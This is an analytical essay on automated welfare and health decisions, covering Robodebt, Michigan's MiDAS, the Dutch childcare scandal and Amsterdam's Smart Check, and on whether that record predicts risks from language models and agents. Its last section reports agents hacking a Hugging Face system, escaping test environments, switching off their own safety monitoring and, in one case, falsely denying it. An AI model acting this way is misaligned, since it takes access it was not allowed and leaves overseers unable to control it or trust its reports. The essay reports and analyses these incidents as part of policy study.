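Welfare agencies have used automated decisions to demand money from people who had not requested anything, and have let those decisions stand unless the person could disprove them. In Utah, by contrast, doctors check the prescriptions that an AI writes at patients' request.

Suppose an agency compares the incomes people reported with tax records and finds 1,000 mismatches, 600 of them innocent. If staff investigate each one before acting, the check wastes some time but does little other harm. Now suppose a computer instead sends all 1,000 people a demand for proof and treats silence as an admission. The check is just as accurate, but if half of the innocent people don't answer, for example because they have moved house or lost their payslips, 300 people are given debts they don't owe.

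### How income averaging created debts

Australia ran such a system, known as Robodebt, from July 2015 to November 2019. Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme used tax office records that give a total for a longer period, often a year. The system spread this total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy 2021). The lawyers in the case called this income averaging.

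Take someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, loses the job, and claims benefit for the second half. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. (These benefit rules are invented.)

| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half |
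|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on real earnings | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$200 | A$200 |

The system calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,200, although she reported everything correctly. If she really had earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, she could also have claimed A$200 a fortnight in the first half, but the calculation does not deduct that amount from the debt.

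Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Suppose someone claims benefits all year, earns A$400 in every second fortnight and nothing in the others, and reports no earnings. They are overpaid A$100 in each fortnight they work. But their average is A$200 a fortnight, which the rules let them earn without losing any benefit, so the system detects no overpayment.

Income averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by a researcher who reported to the later public inquiry, gives the example of students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

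When the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income by a deadline. If they didn't send enough evidence, it issued a debt based on the averages. Some of the payslips people needed were several years old. The government could take the money from tax refunds and bank accounts, and it also used private debt collectors. It used averages to claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

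### Five years of warnings

The scheme had a legal defect from the start. To claim a debt, the government needed evidence of what the person had earned in the fortnights in question, and an average over a longer period is not such evidence. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. According to the inquiry's account, quoted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, passed on to ministers in February 2015 the advice that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed the document containing that advice. Weeks later, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary and, falsely, that the method of assessing income would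 not change. The government expected the package that included the plan to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

By the end of May 2017, the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government kept using it and did not appeal to a court that could have settled the question. In March 2019 it received legal advice that the scheme was probably unlawful. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) recounts that the department then dropped a A$40,000 debt against Madeleine Masterton, who had challenged it in court, and so avoided a ruling. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, when it also conceded another test case, *Amato*.

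### Who paid and who was responsible

In 2020 the government promised to cancel the averaged debts and refund the money, and agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. Murphy approved the settlement in 2021. He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they had known it was unlawful and preferred to assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

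The inquiry was a royal commission, which can compel witnesses and documents. It made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the legal advice had apparently been reversed. The claimants could now argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, and the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. Beach approved the agreement in June 2026. Many claimants can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses. Bereaved relatives can also claim if a debt contributed to a death and they became mentally ill as a result.

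The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is about the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. The settlements come to about A$660 million, so most of the cost seems to be money the government had no legal right to claim.

Few people have faced personal consequences. SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that a public service taskforce found 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct 97 times. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reported on six people referred by the royal commission. The anti-corruption commission found two of them, both senior officials, seriously corrupt. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials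 were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either to prosecutors, because their key admissions cannot be used in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, who said ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. This does not necessarily contradict the royal commission's criticism of him, because a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

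The government accepted all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations, at least in principle, but new law has come slowly. From December 10, 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act requires agencies and larger companies to say in their privacy policies what kinds of important decisions their computer programs make or help to make. This is weaker than requiring them to tell a person that a program has made a decision about them. Parliament acted faster on a different problem, income apportionment, the way the benefits agency had divided people's pay between fortnights before December 2020. Anderson reported in *Commonwealth Ombudsman public statement regarding OMI Income Apportionment Lawfulness* that the agency had paused about 13,000 debt reviews over doubts about whether the method was lawful. In 2025 parliament made the method valid retrospectively and offered modest compensation.

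### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, two years before Robodebt, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a new system, MiDAS, to decide fraud cases automatically, a more serious accusation than Robodebt's. MiDAS also searched claims from the previous six years. According to claimants' lawsuits, it looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and recorded fraud if no answer came within ten days. Claimants also said that it spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with longer periods.

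Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, and that a first state review found an error rate of 93%. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* adds that this rate applied to findings no human had reviewed. Robert Charette reported a fuller count in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, with error rates of 85% for 40,195 fully automated findings and 44% for 22,589 findings with some staff involvement. This makes about 44,000 wrong findings, close to the University of Michigan's (2024) estimate of 40,000 wrongly accused people.

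Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much their involvement helped. But an error rate of 44% is far too high for accusations of fraud, and it suggests that the agency's rules were bad no matter who applied them. The software issued findings in bulk without anyone checking them. Policy made the consequences severe, because Michigan law allowed a penalty of four times the disputed benefits, and the agency had the system impose fines automatically. The state seized wages and tax refunds, and one of the people who spoke to Bridge Magazine went bankrupt.

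The agency settled a federal lawsuit in 2017 and agreed to reverse wrong findings. In a separate case, *Bauserman*, the state argued for years that people could not claim damages from it. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled against the state in 2022, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in early 2024, more than eight years after the case began. Michigan Public reports that the settlement left out some wrongly accused people because it covered only those from whom the state first took money after a certain date.

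### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a risk model helped choose which parents officials investigated, but people made the most damaging decisions. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants.

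From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which paid childcare benefits, used a model trained on past applications to give each new one a risk score. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that these officials did not learn why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority for using nationality data.

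The consequences of a check depended on the law and on how officials interpreted it. They read it as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove the last €100 of her own contribution might have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also refused ordinary payment plans to parents whom they accused of intent or gross negligence. In one notorious case, they stopped the benefits of about 300 families, without using a risk model, because they suspected the families' childminding agency. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

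Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes an algorithm as having played "a leading role". The algorithm did play that role in discriminating between parents when deciding who came under suspicion, but even a perfectly fair model would have sent parents into a process that could ruin them over a missing receipt.

### Was automation to blame?

These failures were arguably more political than technical. Robodebt's income averaging took only one division. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and officials under pressure to find savings set aside the legal advice. It also mattered who was affected. England's government dropped its calculated exam grades four days after publishing them, while Robodebt lasted more than four years because the people it targeted had much less influence.

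Australian officials had averaged incomes before Robodebt and done much less harm. The royal commission found that they had done so "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year. These reviews had probably already found most of the overpayments, according to a passage of the commission's report quoted by Self-Employed Australia. Robodebt issued debts based on averaged incomes to about 100,000 people a year.

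The cost of manual review had unintentionally protected people from unnecessary letters. An agency that has to pay someone to examine each file will choose the files most likely to contain a large overpayment. Once an extra letter costs almost nothing, the agency can also send letters about the remaining files, in which fewer people owe anything. If 60% of the 20,000 most suspicious mismatches are real overpayments, 8,000 people get an unnecessary letter. If only 20% of the next 80,000 are real, another 64,000 people get one. (These percentages are invented.) Automation also removed the employee who might have asked an employer for the real dates of work.

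Total harm is roughly the number of people checked, multiplied by the share wrongly accused and the harm to each of them. In Australia, automation greatly increased the number of people checked and probably the share wrongly accused. The government's decision to make people disprove their debts raised that share further. In the Netherlands, the all-or-nothing rule increased the harm to each person. Politics explains why Robodebt began and why it continued after so many warnings, but an equally determined minister without automation would have needed many more clerks to reach 433,000 people in that time.

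### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam set out in 2019 to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, would flag new welfare applications for investigation but could not reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee would first check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would make the decision. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age. Its designers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They also consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council got some inputs removed but then asked the city to stop, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

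Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should have passed | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

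The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. As with COMPAS, no imperfect model can equalise all these rates when the groups' underlying rates differ. The city chose to equalise the second measure, and reweighted the training data so that applications with real problems counted for less if they came from people with a non-Western nationality and for more if they came from people with a Western one. In tests, the gap almost disappeared.

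In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the new version. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The model probably flagged too many people because cases worth investigating were overrepresented in its training data. More than half of the past investigations used for training had found something worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% is also the share who should be flagged, and the training data differed from the applicants only in this base rate, then a score of 0.56, the threshold for a flag, means a probability of only about 9%. A higher threshold would have solved this. The new bias is harder to explain, though some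 of it may be chance. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12% of the men, a rate 22% higher for the women would not be statistically significant.

The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. Some staff wanted another year of testing, but the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found such a biased system very hard to justify. The city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people. Groot Wassink was right to stop using a model that had no advantage over the caseworkers. But although the city had tried to correct the model's bias, Pulitzer Center reports that the city repeatedly postponed a promised study of bias among its staff.

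### AI and health coverage in the United States

On January 1, 2026, Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older and some disabled people, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI and other software to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes for wounds and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Traditional Medicare had seldom required approval in advance. A clinician must make any decision to refuse payment, but each company's pay depends partly on how much spending it prevents, so it has an incentive to refuse.

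Private Medicare plans have required prior approval for years. The research organisation KFF found that these plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, in whole or in part. People appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly, so appeals changed fewer than 10% of all refusals.

People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the 82% success rate on appeal can't be taken as the error rate for all refusals. Plaintiffs suing the insurer UnitedHealth nevertheless use successful appeals to argue that nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care, is wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue. An independent review of a random sample of refusals would give a much better estimate of the error rate.

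### Which remedies work

Nobody seems to have tested legal remedies for automated benefit decisions in a randomised trial, so the evidence comes mostly from cases where a remedy was missing or a court imposed one. The evidence is strongest for requiring the agency to prove its claim. Once the Australian government conceded that it could not rely on averages alone, it reduced the debts based only on them to zero. This remedy can leave real overpayments uncollected. In the class action, about 202,000 of the 648,000 members had debts that rested largely on payslips and other good evidence, often because they had answered a letter. Comparing records was thus a useful way to decide whom to ask. An agency can keep comparing records if it treats a failure to reply as a reason to contact the employer and not as proof of a debt.

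People can't challenge a decision they haven't heard of. Michigan's state auditor found that the state's unemployment agency had not properly notified people accused of fraud in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). When people did appeal, the fraud finding was upheld only 8% of the time.

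An explanation helps most if it is detailed enough to check, which a letter saying only that income "did not match" is not. When Idaho cut the care budgets of disabled people in 2011 and 2012, it at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court ordered the state to disclose it. Experts then found serious faults in the data and the statistics, and in 2016 the court ruled the state's method unconstitutional.

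In Australia, appeals corrected individual errors but did not stop the scheme, because the government could lose a case, cancel that one debt and keep pursuing everyone else's. The 29 tribunal rulings amounted to about one for every 15,000 people who received an averaged debt. Appeals would protect more people if an agency that kept losing on the same point had to either apply the ruling to everyone or take the question to a higher court. Murphy thought either step could have prevented the hardship. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI decisions only slightly in a study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*.

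Class actions won compensation in both Australia and Michigan, but only years after people had lost the money. To protect people sooner, an agency would have to suspend collection automatically when someone disputes a debt, and check a random sample of its decisions each month, including those nobody has appealed. At an error rate of 85%, such a check of 100 of MiDAS's automated findings in its first month would almost certainly have found more than 70 wrong ones.

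## How far the record applies to language models and agents

MiDAS and Robodebt were crude programs. Whether a better model would prevent similar failures depends on what caused each one. An old failure is a good predictor of a new one if the new system shares its cause, even if the two systems have little else in common. A language model works very differently from a program that divides a year's pay by 26, but an agency could use either to issue debts that people have to disprove.

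### Which failures a better model prevents

One rough test is to imagine replacing the old system with a far more capable one that gets the same data, the same target and the same role in the organisation.

| Cause of failure | Example | Would a more capable model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | INTERNIST-1 had no profile of a main disease in 23 of 42 cases | Yes |
| No common sense | MYCIN accepted amniotic fluid from a male patient | Yes |
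| Stale data | Google Flu Trends kept the same fit for a year at a time | Only if it also got newer data |
| Wrong target | Hospital software predicted costs in place of health needs | No, it would have predicted costs better |
| Shared methods | Share funds held similar positions in August 2007 | No, if rivals used the same model |
| Weak appeals | Australians had to disprove their debts | No |

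The first two failures came from limited capability and the other four from the setting in which the systems were used. The division isn't perfect, because a language model can object to its instructions. If a hospital asked one to design a score based on costs, it might well warn that poorer patients cost less because they get less treatment. But somebody would still have to act on the warning. Robodebt failed even though government lawyers had questioned income averaging in 2014.

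A more capable system can also lead to larger failures of the setting, because organisations use it for more decisions. If an agency's error rate falls from 5% to 1% but it decides ten times as many cases, it makes twice as many wrong decisions.

### The case for continuity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the paper against predictive optimisation, make the best-known case that AI will behave like earlier technologies. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products, and argues that adoption takes decades. Electricity hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after the first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs around it.

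Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took over two decades because developers had to show a car was safe in easy conditions before they could collect data in harder ones. Most of the roughly 50 uses of predictive optimisation they had catalogued relied on old methods such as regression, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. They also describe a "capability-reliability gap" between doing a task sometimes and doing it dependably. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, would complete only 37% of 100-step tasks.

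Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), reduces the argument to the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so institutions have many chances to intervene, even if the models improve very fast. If that is right, the record of decision-support systems in hospitals, banks and welfare agencies is a good guide to what comes next, because it mostly shows how institutions used those systems.

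The first Epic sepsis model is a poor example of why adoption is slow, though Narayanan and Kapoor use it as one. They attribute its failure to errors that are hard to catch in complex models, but it was a form of logistic regression, which long predates the recent boom in machine learning. Hospitals also adopted it quickly and were slow to drop it after Epic had released a replacement, so slow institutions do not always make people safer.

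### Generality and speed

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply posted online, accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow adoption but argues that the slowness is evidence about institutions, not AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours, and suggested that personal computers might have spread faster. The reply argues that AI should instead be compared with smartphones and social media, which spread within years, and points out that a survey of adults misses companies that build models into their own software.

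It also objects that if we always judge a new technology by earlier ones, we can never predict a change larger than any before it. That is true, but it doesn't show that AI is such a change. The reply's main argument for that is AI's generality, since AI can increasingly do the thinking itself in almost any subject, whereas earlier machines extended what people could do with their minds.

Language models are general, which is a strong reason to disregard the older systems' failures of capability. INTERNIST-1's disease profiles took years of work and were useless outside internal medicine. A current language model contains most of that knowledge and also covers unrelated fields such as tax law. It can also notice many strange cases that a rule-writer never considered, and failure on such cases was the main weakness of expert systems.

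But a system that detects an unusual patient may still not detect that its own answer is unreliable. John McCarthy complained that expert systems didn't recognise their limits. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues in which language models named the final diagnosis very accurately but were weaker at listing the alternatives a doctor should consider, which matter most when the obvious diagnosis is wrong.

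The evidence on how quickly AI is being adopted is mixed. Utah is introducing AI prescriptions cautiously, but Medicare brought AI into coverage decisions in six states at once, and American bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance on models. The safety rules that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow adoption are therefore missing in some places where they would matter.

They made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. A tie is consistent with the prediction, but another year of similar progress would refute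 it.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October, is the most impressive medical result of 2026 for the view that language models may do better than earlier systems. MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another argues against the leading diagnosis. The system starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) report the results.

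| Cases | MAI-DxO right | Generalist doctors right |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| 325 more typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

INTERNIST-1's builders also used cases from this journal but had to leave out more than half of them, whereas Microsoft's researchers used 304 consecutive cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Microsoft study, shows that most of the ability came from the general model. OpenAI's o3 was right in 78.6% of the hard cases by itself and 81.9% with the panel, so missing knowledge is no longer the main obstacle to diagnosis. The panel made more difference to the cost of tests, which fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case.

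The patients in the study were simulated. In the 2025 version, doctors and AI sent questions to a second language model, the "gatekeeper", which had the full case file and revealed a finding only when someone asked for it. If the file didn't contain a test result, the gatekeeper generated a plausible one. A panel of doctors reviewed 508 of its answers and flagged eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis. A third model graded the final answers.

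Simulation lets researchers give every participant the same patient, without risk of harm, and test hundreds of rare diseases that a single hospital might wait decades to see. This design is also harder than the usual written case because the system has to work out what to ask. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the scores, since MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which the journal published after the models' training data ended.

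But the simulation was easier than real practice because the gatekeeper's invented results always fitted the rest of the case. Real laboratories sometimes return misleading results, and real patients forget things. None of the hard cases involved a healthy person, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms, which can greatly outnumber correct diagnoses when a disease is rare.

The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage. They were generalists working alone and by text, and they could finish a case only by naming a disease. In practice, many would have referred such patients to a specialist. Allowing referral as an answer would also have better tested whether the system could identify cases beyond its ability.

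Some earlier systems did much worse at new sites even though their first tests had used real patients. The Leeds abdominal pain program's accuracy was about 33 percentage points lower even at the best of the Scottish hospitals. If MAI-DxO's accuracy fell by as much on the emergency cases, it would be 47%, the same as the doctors'. This only gives an idea of scale, because a language model doesn't share all of the Leeds program's limitations. But MAI-DxO's accuracy would still depend on how well people describe their symptoms and on how common each disease is locally.

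There is some evidence that language models keep their advantage outside simulations. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) summarises another *Science* study, in which OpenAI's o1 beat doctors on tasks that included real emergency cases. The assistant tested in Nairobi's clinics also reduced errors during ordinary visits. But most hospitals would give MAI-DxO's advice to a doctor, and doctors with AI advice have often done worse than the AI alone.

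Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors. EconoTimes reports no start date. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, reports that the emergency cases also came from Beth Israel Deaconess, through MIMIC, a database of its hospital records. The hard cases came from Massachusetts General Hospital, also in Boston, so even an excellent result in the planned study would leave open how the system performs elsewhere.

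### Systems that choose their own actions

Earlier systems also took action without a person. Portfolio insurance programs sold futures and MiDAS imposed fines, but their builders had decided in advance what each program could do. MiDAS could fine the wrong person, but it had no way to break into an employer's computer to find the missing wage records.

An agent gets a goal and chooses the steps itself. If it can pick from 20 commands at each of ten steps, there are about ten trillion possible sequences, so nobody can review them all beforehand. Developers of agents have to worry about unforeseen actions as well as the unforeseen cases that writers of expert systems faced.

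OpenAI's disclosures are the fullest public record of such actions so far. In September 2026 the company published six incidents under a new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October it had published 19, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. In the best-known case, an agent hacked a system belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*).

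On October 20, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents had kept pushing to finish a task, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

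If over-persistence is the right explanation, part of the problem is familiar, because finishing the task is a proxy for doing what the user wants, just as cost was a proxy for illness. The new problem is that an agent may undermine the safeguards themselves by switching off a monitor or giving a false account of its work. Training that penalises visible shortcuts can also make a model stop mentioning them. In the older systems, a bad risk score did not interfere with the appeals process, and XCON could not hide rules from its maintainers.

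These incidents count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not while they develop it. Some agents escaped their test environments and caused trouble before any customer had them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an agent with internet access is already deployed in the sense that matters, and that limiting its access is ordinary engineering. But institutions would then have less time to prepare than the original argument suggested. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide also says that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard", which is hard to reconcile with a leading developer taking months to find or report critical incidents.

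They acknowledge that a reader can accept their argument about the economy and reject the one about safety. The 2026 evidence supports roughly that position. Hospitals and agencies are repeating earlier mistakes with current models, but the agent incidents have no close precedent in the older record.

### Evidence that would settle more of the dispute

The best test of whether a general diagnostic system stays accurate when moved to new places would be a trial of one such system at ten or more varied hospitals. If its accuracy fell at unfamiliar hospitals as much as the Leeds program's did, the old record would apply almost unchanged. If its accuracy stayed within a few points everywhere without local refitting, the record would be a poor guide to this kind of failure. The trial should include healthy patients and let the system refer a case. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg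 Estévez and Kather, 2026) also recommends testing whether an agent works safely and uses resources sensibly on the way to its answer.

After release, organisations could review a random sample of real decisions and record the cause of each error. Errors from missing knowledge should become rarer with each new model. If most errors come from old records, bad targets or unanswered complaints, as the case for continuity implies, better models won't remove them.

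The most useful figure for agents would be the number of serious incidents per million tasks, but nobody publishes it, and existing counts can't replace it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents. Each entry was represented by one media article, so the total partly reflects what journalists chose to cover. Parekh (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, but we can't tell much from that number without knowing how many tasks the agents performed or how serious the episodes were. If incidents rise from 10 to 30 a year while tasks rise from one million to ten million, the rate falls from ten per million to three.

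A falling rate of serious incidents would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view if it resulted from ordinary measures such as restricted access and better monitoring. Developers usually change the model and the safeguards together, so to separate the two effects they would have to run older and newer models on the same tasks under the same restrictions. If the more capable models caused serious incidents more often in that test, the history of decision-support systems would be a poor guide to how dangerous agents could become.
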